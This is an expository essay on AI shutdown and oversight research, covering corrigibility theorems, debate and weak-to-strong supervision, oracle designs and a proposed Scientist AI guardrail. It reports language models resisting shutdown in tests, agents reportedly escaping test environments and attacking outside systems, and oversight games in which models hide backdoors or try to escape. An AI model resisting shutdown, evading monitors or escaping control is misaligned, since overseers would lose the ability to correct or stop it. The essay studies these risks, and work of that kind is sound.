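The agent may also use the button to avoid bad news. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if the coin lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent would expect 10 if the button isn't pressed. The correction would give it the same expected 10 if the arm presses the button. The agent therefore prefers to build the arm, even though the arm doesn't change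 the odds of heads. By similar reasoning, it would want to stop people from switching it off after good news.

Later designs fixed part of this. *Human Control* (2023) describes one, called causal indifference, in which the agent doesn't try to influence its instructions but prepares for whichever ones might come, so it has a reason to build machines that can stop. It also reports that nobody had yet found an algorithm that makes a system accept correction in every plausible toy example. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the negative results to a broad class of simple reward maximisers. In its model, the agent earns no reward after shutdown, but it still earns a positive reward in some states that people consider catastrophic.

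In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong tried to keep agents from learning to avoid interruption in the first place. Imagine a warehouse robot whose operators stop it whenever it gets too close to a loading door. The robot loses reward each time, so it might learn to keep away from the operators. A common method called Q-learning can avoid this. The robot keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how good action $a$ is in state $s$. After receiving reward $r$ and reaching a new state $s'$, it moves the estimate towards

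$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $\gamma$ is again the discount rate on later rewards. The formula uses the best action the robot could take next, even if the operators are about to make it do something else. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the result, methods of this kind can learn the same best policy as they would without interference, provided the interruptions aren't too frequent.

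*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that Q-learning agents behave as if they will always act optimally, so they effectively ignore the chance that people will change their software. That is useful for training a warehouse robot, but it would be much harder to keep a superintelligence from considering its own off switch when it plans.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggest the opposite design, a system whose goal is to be shut down. If it escaped human control and reached its off button, it would shut itself down. But while it couldn't reach the button, it might threaten or frighten people into pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than Soares and colleagues do, but a design that gives a powerful system any reason to alarm people needs very good answers to that problem.

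### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

For Thornley, the shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems that cover more kinds of agent than the results of Soares and colleagues:

1. If an agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, it will try to prevent the press. If it prefers what it expects after a press, it will try to cause one.
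2. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
3. An agent patient enough to be useful will accept costs now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

The third theorem is a particular problem because people want patient agents for long projects. An agent can leave the button alone only if it violates at least one of each theorem's conditions. In 2024, Thornley found no condition that was clearly both practical and helpful to drop.

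Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts one of the conditions, that an agent cares about what happens after it tampers with the button but not about the tampering itself. His example is a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog would rather eat it, other things being equal, but prefers to let go once his owner has asked. An artificial agent could have similar conditional preferences. But such a dog might still learn to carry things out of earshot to avoid being told to drop them, so a safe agent must also be willing to hear the order.

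Thornley's own proposal is an agent that can't compare every pair of outcomes. Suppose you can't decide between a week in Rome and a week in the mountains. If you were indifferent, an extra ten euros to spend in Rome would settle it. If it doesn't, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. He wants agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length. A coin-collecting agent would prefer three coins to two if it is going to run for an hour either way. It would have no preference between three coins in one hour and six in two hours, and adding a coin to either would not create one. A slight advantage was enough to make Carey's indifferent system avoid its switch, but it would not have that effect on this agent.

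In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley, Alexander Roman and colleagues (2025) trained simple agents in small grid worlds to behave this way. They reduced an agent's reward each time it repeated a run length. The agents learned to vary the length of their runs while still collecting coins well. Cullen and colleagues have since tried the method on a language model. But choosing a short run in a grid world is very different from accepting the end of a project that an agent has worked on for months.

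Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem make a system much less useful. This might be true of Thornley's agents, because an agent that doesn't care how long it runs may also have little reason to charge its battery before a delivery.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this idea with the off-switch game. In its model, the person sends the system a shutdown instruction and information about which tasks she prefers. Her task preferences should not affect how the system treats the instruction, or vice versa. "Non-Archimedean" means that no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another, so a system could rank obeying a shutdown instruction above any amount of finished work.

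### Do models resist shutdown, or misunderstand their orders?

In some tests, AI models have interfered with shutdown to continue a task. Researchers disagree about whether the models were avoiding shutdown itself or had received unclear instructions.

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish asked models to solve a list of maths problems. Partway through, the researchers warned the models that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. This arguably left it unclear which instruction mattered more. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to zero in OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2 per cent in its o3, but stayed at 72 per cent in xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent only when they said that this instruction took priority over all others.

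Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind clarified the instructions further, telling three models to allow the shutdown by continuing to request the next task. Thorstad reports that resistance then disappeared in all three. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models that they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. If the models had been trying to survive, being told this should have made them resist more.

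Thorstad adds that the original study used only one task, in which nothing terrible could happen. He thinks this is little evidence that future systems would resist shutdown when their actions threatened humanity. That seems right, but the explanation that the instructions were unclear is only partly reassuring, because an operator may not have time in an emergency to find the wording that works. A wider range of tests would help, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn any recorded sequence of an agent's actions into a shutdown test.

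### Switching off something that runs in many places

Even a system that doesn't resist can be hard to stop. A company may run thousands of copies of a model in data centres that belong to several cloud providers, while its customers use the copies to control their own software. If the company has published the model, other people may have copies that the company doesn't know about. To stop the system, somebody has to find every copy and have the authority to turn it off.

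Shutting down at once could also be dangerous. Soares and colleagues ask what an AI system should do if it is told to shut down while putting up a building. If it immediately stops controlling its heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby. If it first takes down what it has built, parts of the system may have to keep running for days. A system that runs a power grid would need a similar plan for handing over control, and people would have to be able to run the grid without it.

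In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to have a "kill switch". He reopened the question on 18 September 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he asked state agencies to recommend how the law could require such a switch. The order did not create one, as La Nación's *Gavin Newsom avanza con una ley que busca “Apagar la IA”* (2026) points out, but it also asked how an independent organisation could keep checking that any switch works.

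The agencies' report came out on 16 November. It recommends that companies prepare plans for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). To issue an order, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

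Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, from the United Arab Emirates, reports that under the shutdown plans, companies would work with cloud providers to halt training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent specialists would regularly test the plans, including whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. These tests could reveal missing permissions and forgotten copies. They would be weaker evidence about a system that could recognise a test and cooperate until it received a real shutdown order.

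None of this was law when the report came out. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* notes that legislators could propose new bills when they returned on 7 December.

The report also acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. A state can order a company under its jurisdiction to shut a model down, but that won't stop a copy on a computer nobody has identified. The expiring tokens that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed would stop even that copy, but only if it ran on chips that require them.

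## Could people supervise a system that is smarter than they are?

An off switch helps only if somebody can tell when to use it. That gets harder when a system does work its supervisors could not do themselves, because they may not recognise a bad result. Training has the same problem, because human raters who can't tell a sound answer from one that merely looks sound will reward both. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that would let a weaker supervisor judge a stronger system.

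### When checking is easier than doing

People can often check work they couldn't have done, such as the proofs that Tegmark and Omohundro want AI systems to supply. Similarly, a chess amateur may think a move is strong until somebody shows her the reply that wins her queen. Finding the proof or the reply is the hard part, and whoever finds it can present it in a form that others can verify.

A plan to reform a country's pensions over thirty years is harder to judge, because the results arrive long after the decision and experts disagree about what would count as success. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call a task "crisp" if it has clear criteria for success and "fuzzy" if it does not. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when people's judgements tend to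 be wrong in the same direction, because asking more people then doesn't help.

Even in chess, checking has limits. You can prove that a move is bad by finding a refutation, but to prove that it is good you would have to answer every possible reply, and there are far too many to go through.

### Debate between AI systems

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using a second AI system to find the important objections to the first one's answer. Both systems answer the same question, possibly with the same answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner, so each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

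Suppose the two systems, Alice and Bob, are debating where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this one line of argument until it reaches a point she can settle, without comparing every destination. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

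Irving and colleagues support the idea with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require. They replace the human judge with a simple program $H$ that must finish quickly, in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, $H$ can answer only questions that are quick to solve. If one powerful adviser offers it solutions, it can also answer those whose solutions are quick to check. With two debaters, Alice wins question $q$ if

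$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1.$$

This means that Alice can open with a statement $x_0$ and answer every reply Bob might make until the judge accepts her case. If both sides play perfectly, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomically long time.

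For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a trillion, which is too many for the judge to count. She must also give the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 40 splits, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

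The theorem assumes that Bob always picks the right half. If he doesn't, the lie goes undetected. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach this limit. In their first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy was 59.4 per cent when the pixels were random and 88.9 per cent when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. But the debaters could not lie about the pixels, as they could about the evidence in an ordinary argument.

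### Arguments that cost too much to refute

In the original theory, an honest debater might need an impossible amount of computing to defend the truth. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest system can win with a manageable amount of computing, even against a dishonest one with vastly more. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form people could judge, which gives up much of the advantage of following a single line of argument.

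If the debaters don't write out the whole argument, a dishonest one can break an easy question into very hard parts. Both sides may know that one of the parts is false, but the honest side can't find out which. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that such arguments had already emerged unplanned in earlier experiments. They propose that Alice still divide her claim into parts, but that Bob, her opponent, only estimate how likely each part is to be true. Alice must then choose a part and argue that his estimate is too high or too low. If neither of them can locate the flaw, she can't show that his doubts are unreasonable, and he wins.

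Under these rules, Alice can lose even when her argument is correct. Suppose a conclusion is true only if a hundred independent claims are all true. If Bob gives each claim a probability of 99.9 per cent, the conclusion is about 90 per cent likely. If he gives each 99 per cent, that falls to about 37 per cent, and Alice may be unable to show that 99 is too low. The guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore covers only "stable" arguments, where small changes in the estimates don't overturn the conclusion. This resembles the cautious program checker, which rejects any program it cannot prove safe. Three of the authors later found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the main theorem.

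### How real judges do

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific topics. Human judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. It did not rise when a single adviser argued for one answer. The improvement is encouraging, but the final accuracy is only 7.6 points above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3 per cent.

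The same study found mixed results for AI judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, though chance could explain the fall. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that on code and logic puzzles a critic helped in three of five pairings of models. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so the benefit came from a single good objection rather than the long exchanges on which the theorem depends.

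Judges also respond to style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that rhetorical techniques moved people towards whichever side used them, right or wrong. People judging a superintelligence would be weak judges, and a less combative format may suit weak judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest AI judges did 6.3 per cent better on average when the two systems worked through their disagreement together, though stronger judges did slightly worse.

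### Supervision in stages

People might be able to supervise a superintelligence indirectly, by supervising a system slightly more capable than themselves, using it to help supervise a better one, and so on. The overseer at each stage could be an agent or a non-agentic guardrail that only estimates risk. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes an early version called amplification, in which developers train a system on hard questions by combining answers to easier ones.

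Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often such a chain would hold. They had language models play games in which one model, the overseer, tries to stop another from getting away with something. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If the overseer has rating $E_G$ and its opponent $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

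$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

A player rated 400 points below an opponent should therefore score $1/11$, or about 9 per cent, and one rated 800 points below should score about 1 per cent. Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings for playing each side of each game. For general ability they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They then fitted lines relating general ability to skill at each game, and estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability:

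| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out with the other villagers which player is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that the other model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest figure, but a judge could score 50 per cent by tossing a coin. In the other three games, the overseer does about as well as a chess player facing an opponent rated 400 points higher. These estimates assume the number of stages that works best, and they fall further as the gap between overseer and system grows.

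Whether stages help depends on who has the advantage when both sides are equally able. Take the simplest version of the model, in which general ability improves both sides' play at the same rate, and suppose the total gap is 1,000 points:

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One step of 1,000 points | Five steps of 200 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.08% |
| 600 points | 9% | 62% |

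Every step must succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. With no advantage, the overseer is the weaker player in all five games and splitting the gap lowers the chance of success, but with a large advantage it is the stronger player every time. This is a good reason to look for kinds of oversight that favour the overseer, as Engels and colleagues recommend, before relying on a long chain. Even a 62 per cent chance of success would be far too low if one failure meant losing control for good.

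The percentages from these games are better for comparing kinds of oversight than for predicting whether people would keep control. The researchers told the stronger models to deceive, whereas a real system might not try to, or might do it much better than a model playing a part. They tested single steps and calculated the results for chains by assuming that the steps are independent. In practice, an overseer that misses a problem may pass it on to the next system, which then has the same blind spot. Chatbot Arena measures what people like, which only roughly matches ability. No one knows how many Elo points separate people from a superintelligence, or whether the fitted lines continue that far.

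### Strong students with weak teachers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues studied a more direct form of supervision, which trains a strong model on a weaker model's answers. The strong model may avoid copying the weaker model's mistakes because it already knows a lot from earlier training, and the answers may mainly show it which task to do. But it can learn consistent mistakes because, unlike scattered ones, they form a pattern, and consistent mistakes are what make the hardest fuzzy tasks dangerous.

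According to *Trust Functions* (2026), early studies found that student models could surpass their teachers but still did worse than models trained on correct answers. The paper claims to nearly close that gap with a method that learns when to trust the teacher. The mathematical analysis in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the main limits are the quality of the teacher and the training objective. It also advises against training the student for too long, because the student then begins to fit the teacher's errors. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) finds that success with poor feedback depends largely on what the model learned before it was trained on that feedback.

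The method in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) lets the strong model decide whether it needs the weak teacher's answers. This improved results in the experiments, but it would be poorly suited to controlling a superintelligence, because the system would decide when to ignore its supervisors. The teachers and students in that study also differed only in size, while a future system might reason and plan differently from its supervisors. Researchers can tell that a student has surpassed its teacher because they have the correct answers, which nobody would have for questions that only a superintelligence could answer.

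### Giving the research to AI systems

Some developers hope that AI systems will do much of the research needed to align their successors. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested part of this idea on ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt was limited to about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents could see their scores on three to five public tests and build on each other's results for up to 48 hours. The researchers kept another test hidden and rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

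The agents reduced all ten faults, and the improvements carried over to the hidden tests and to models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method for one of seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could keep improving theirs. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so luck probably raised it.

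Another experiment resembles supervision in stages. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model (158 against 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index). After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best attempt scored 65 per cent on an automated behaviour audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the audit covered only the ten faults.

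This is good evidence that AI systems can speed up alignment work when they have a reliable measure of success, but it is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because public tests for them exist, and they didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. They also warn that a dangerous fault may be too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for it.

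Bowkis and colleagues think the most important parts of alignment research have no such score. Researchers must judge whether good test results mean that the next system is safe to use, and then combine many studies into one judgement. Suppose five studies each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system. The chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but could be nearly 1 in 10 if the errors come from a shared assumption. Copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions, and training on human approval leaves the mistakes that people are least likely to notice.

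AI reviewers don't yet solve this problem. In *Tampered ML* (2026), leading models compared pairs of research proposals that differed by one planted flaw, and they missed many of the flaws. In other sciences, researchers correct such mistakes when later experiments fail, but in alignment they may not get a second attempt. Bowkis and colleagues want automated researchers that can make these judgements reliably the first time, and they doubt that existing methods are enough. Debate, for instance, has no good way yet to combine pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

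## Could an AI that only answers questions be both safe and useful?

People would have less to supervise if a superintelligence were an oracle, an AI that only answers questions and takes no actions of its own. A doctor could ask it what might work against a new infection, then take as long as she liked to check the answer before treating anyone. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in 2012 that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Stuart Russell would choose an oracle if superintelligence were only a decade away.

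An AI that only answers questions, called an oracle, is still an agent if it pursues correct answers as a goal. Like other agents, it has a reason to acquire more computers, because they would help it achieve its goal. Its answers also change what people do, even if it has no other way to affect the outside world.

### Advice without action

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a related design in 2012, in a critique of the institute now called MIRI. He compared a "tool AI" to Google Maps, which works out the best route and shows it to the driver but doesn't drive the car. A tool AI would calculate which action best served a stated aim, then display that action with its likely consequences and the main alternatives, whereas an agent would carry out the action itself. Karnofsky thought MIRI had neglected this option, even though most software already works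 this way.

Yudkowsky replied the same year that the comparison leaves out the hard part. A driver mostly wants to arrive quickly and can quickly see whether a route is sensible. A plan for curing a disease would have far too many consequences for anyone to read through, so the tool would have to select which plans and consequences to show. To include the consequences people would consider disastrous, it would need detailed information about what people value, which brings back the alignment problem.

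This is a strong objection to a tool that makes plans. It is weaker against a system that only estimates how likely a stated event is, because people can write the plan themselves and ask about each risk that worries them, though they would still have to think of the right questions.

### How an accurate forecast can steer people

Even a system that only gives probabilities can influence events. Suppose a newspaper publishes an oracle's forecast of whether a bank will fail this month. Two different forecasts could each be accurate. If the forecast is 5 per cent, customers stay calm and the chance of failure is 5 per cent. If it is 99 per cent, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 99 per cent.

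Now suppose training penalises the oracle by the square of its error, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. When a forecast $p$ is accurate, the average penalty is $p(1-p)$. For the two forecasts this gives

$$0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099.$$

The forecast that ruins the bank receives about a fifth of the penalty because it makes the future easier to predict. An oracle could learn to favour such forecasts without any goal concerning banks. But this can happen only if its developers score it on events that its own published answers have affected. An oracle trained only on old records would not be rewarded for causing a panic.

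Armstrong's "counterfactual oracle" keeps the scoring but removes the incentive. After the oracle writes its answer, a random device hides it from everyone one time in a hundred, say, until the outcome is known, and the operators then score it. The other 99 times, people read the answer and the oracle gets no score. An oracle built to maximise its score should therefore answer as if nobody will read it. An unread forecast causes no panic, so its best forecast for the bank is 5 per cent. The oracle can't predict whether the device will hide its answer, so people see the same forecast.

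The answers predict what would happen if nobody read them. A ministry could use them to estimate how many people a flood would kill without a warning, but not how many would die after it published the forecast. The method also works only for questions whose answers people can eventually check. And it assumes that the oracle tries to maximize only its score on the present question. If it also tried to score well on later questions, it could use the answers people read to make those questions easier.

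### The Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a more ambitious kind of oracle called Scientist AI. One part would develop theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to help human scientists, to check the actions of AI agents, and eventually to help researchers build a superintelligence more safely. It could also suggest which experiment would best distinguish between two theories, so a laboratory wouldn't need an agent for that.

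Most older work on oracles starts with a finished superintelligence and tries to contain it. Bengio and his colleagues instead want to train the system so that it never acquires preferences about the world. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in June 2025 to build this system, describes the idea in an overview listed on its *Research* page. Agency depends on intelligence, goals and the means to act, and the design limits the last two without limiting intelligence.

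In 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gave a formal version of the 2025 paper, which contains no equations. The formal version has three stages, which prepare the data, train a predictor and control the release of its answers.

#### Recording who said what

The first stage is meant to keep the predictor from picking up human goals by imitation. It records most text as something that somebody said. For example, a claim by the Flat Earth Society that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards becomes a record that the society made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Greetings and matters of taste are recorded the same way, so "Red is the best colour" becomes a record that a particular person said it.

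Only direct measurements, the results of computer calculations and proven statements count as observed facts. The system must treat the truth of any other claim as unknown and estimate it. For every record of the form "someone claimed X", training must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. People often say things because they are true, so the researchers expect that estimating whether X is true will help explain who said it and when.

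#### Estimating what is true

The predictor then learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that someone should have after combining prior beliefs with the evidence. Using $P_0$ for the prior and $D_n$ for a dataset of $n$ records, the target is

$$P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n).$$

Suppose the prior probability that a drug works is 10 per cent, and an article claims that it does. If researchers would publish such an article 80 per cent of the time when the drug works and 20 per cent of the time when it doesn't, the new probability is

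$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 0.31.$$

A second, independent article with the same reliability would raise the probability to 64 per cent, but one that merely repeats the first should leave it at 31 per cent. This is why the records also include the author, place and date of each claim.

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior over everything that can be put into words, so a neural network $Q$ estimates it. The network can answer a question directly, or a second component, the Explainer, can first suggest intermediate statements that bear on it. For a mathematical conjecture, these might be the steps of a possible proof. The network estimates how likely each statement is to be true and combines the results. People can also inspect the statements.

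The researchers call the predictor honest if its answers depend on the evidence and its prior beliefs, not on what the answers would cause. An honest predictor can still be wrong. They don't plan to start from an existing language model, which would already have learned to imitate people, but they suggest retraining one as an experiment.

### Training that ignores consequences

The central requirement is consequence invariance. Informally, this means that no part of training may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what happens, or might happen, when people use its answers. The predictor can still learn to forecast those effects. In the bank example, training may correct a poor estimate of what customers would do after reading a gloomy forecast, but it may not favour a predictor because the bank later failed or survived. Developers can add whether the bank failed to the records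 for a later training run, where it counts as ordinary evidence.

The formal definition uses a thought experiment in which somebody swaps the labels on future events. A permitted swap, $\sigma$, leaves the past alone and exchanges only futures that the prior treats as equally likely. If $\sigma Q$ is the predictor with its answers swapped in the same way, the training objective $J$ must satisfy

$$J(Q) = J(\sigma Q) \quad \text{for every permitted } \sigma,$$

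and each step of training must treat the two predictors alike. Take a future coin toss that people's reaction to a forecast might somehow influence. If training prefers a predictor whose answers lead to heads over its mirror image, whose answers lead to tails, then it is responding to consequences and fails the test.

The test has gaps. If the past already settles an outcome, no permitted swap changes it, so the condition does not constrain predictions about it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also gives an example in which forecasts nudge a point left or right along a line. A predictor that passes the test can't steer the point towards a chosen spot on the right, because it would have to pull equally towards the matching spot on the left. But it could still steer towards the middle, which is its own mirror image. The researchers acknowledge the condition would be hard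 to verify by observing a system's behaviour, and they hope to write a training objective that satisfies it by construction.

Developers would also have to follow the rule when choosing between versions of the predictor. If a company kept dropping versions whose forecasts annoyed its customers, it would be selecting for consequences even if its training code did not. The design rules out choosing versions this way within a training run. It would be much harder to keep commercial success from influencing which designs stay in use over many years.

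None of this stops a published forecast from affecting events. The design therefore asks the predictor what would happen if each possible forecast came out, and looks for one that would remain accurate after people had read it. If $\widetilde{Q}$ is the published forecast that $y$ will happen, given background $x$, the condition on its value $q$ is

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\widetilde{Q} = q)\big),$$

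where "do" means that somebody actually publishes it. For the bank, both 5 and 99 per cent pass. Separate code, whose rules people can read and audit, then chooses between them, perhaps by taking the one with less predicted harm. So the system still influences the bank's future, but openly, under a rule that people wrote. The 2025 paper suggests another solution, close to Armstrong's, which is to ask for predictions about an imagined world where the Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no effect.

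### When the guardrail withholds an answer

Before an answer goes out, a guardrail compares two predictions about a harmful event $H$ that the designers have described in ordinary language. One is the probability of $H$ if the system answers, and the other is its probability if the system stays silent. The comparison uses log-odds, where

$$\mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If answering would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold $\alpha$, the system returns no prediction.

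Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.7, which means roughly doubling the odds, and somebody asks how to make a toxin more stable. The predictor estimates a 0.01 per cent chance of a mass poisoning if the system stays silent and 0.04 per cent if it answers. The increase is

$$\mathrm{logit}(0.0004) - \mathrm{logit}(0.0001) \approx 1.39,$$

which is above the threshold, so the guardrail withholds the answer.

A rule based on log-odds is more likely to block an answer that multiplies a small risk than one that raises a large risk by a small fraction. If another answer raised the chance of a disaster from 10 to 12 per cent, the log-odds would rise by only about 0.2, so the guardrail would release it. Yet that answer adds two percentage points of risk, more than sixty times as much as the answer about the toxin. Designers who cared about the total number of deaths would need a stricter threshold or an additional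 rule.

Small increases can also add up. Fifty answers that each raised the log-odds by 0.1 would all pass, but together they could raise a risk of 0.01 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. The researchers recognise this and suggest giving the system a total risk budget, but leave the details for later. The rule also assumes that not answering is safe, which might not be true when the question is about an outbreak that is already spreading.

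People still have to define the harm. The researchers concede that a definition that a powerful system couldn't get around would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think a rougher definition is enough, because only the guardrail uses it and the predictor isn't trained to find its loopholes.

The guardrail relies on the same predictor whose answers it checks. If that predictor consistently underestimated harm, the guardrail would let its dangerous answers through, so the case for safety depends on showing that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor.

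### What the safety bound proves

Training begins with random settings, so in principle it could produce many different predictors. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* counts one as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$, over the whole period of use, by more than a chosen limit compared with never answering at all. The argument then sorts predictors into bands according to their score on the training objective, so that everything in a band is about equally far from the ideal posterior. It uses two numbers:

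- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most by which training can multiply that share in any band.

The theorem is that at every step $t$ of training,

$$\Pr(\text{the predictor at step } t \text{ is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Suppose at most one in a million predictors in each band were dangerous, and training could make dangerous ones at most a hundred times more common. After training, at most 1 in 10,000 in each band would be dangerous. The overall chance of getting a dangerous predictor is an average over the bands, so it would also be at most 1 in 10,000.

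Nearly everything therefore depends on whether the two numbers are small. The case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm would require many errors that fit together. The researchers imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and a harm that occurs only if it wrongly approves 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1 per cent chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be

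$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}.$$

They offer this only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But if errors are dependent, the dangerous share could be much larger. A predictor that failed to understand how harm builds up slowly could make all 10,000 errors for that one reason. If one predictor in a thousand had that blind spot, the dangerous share would be at least one in a thousand. The paper's appendix acknowledges that the argument from rarity can fail when dangerous errors coincide with common ways for predictors to differ.

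$C_{\text{bad}}$ may be small because training does not reward dangerous predictors for the harm they cause, which removes one reason for them to become more common. They could still become more common by accident if the features that make a predictor easy to train also tend to make it underestimate harm. The theorem requires only that $C_{\text{bad}}$ be finite, and a finite value can be large enough to make the bound useless.

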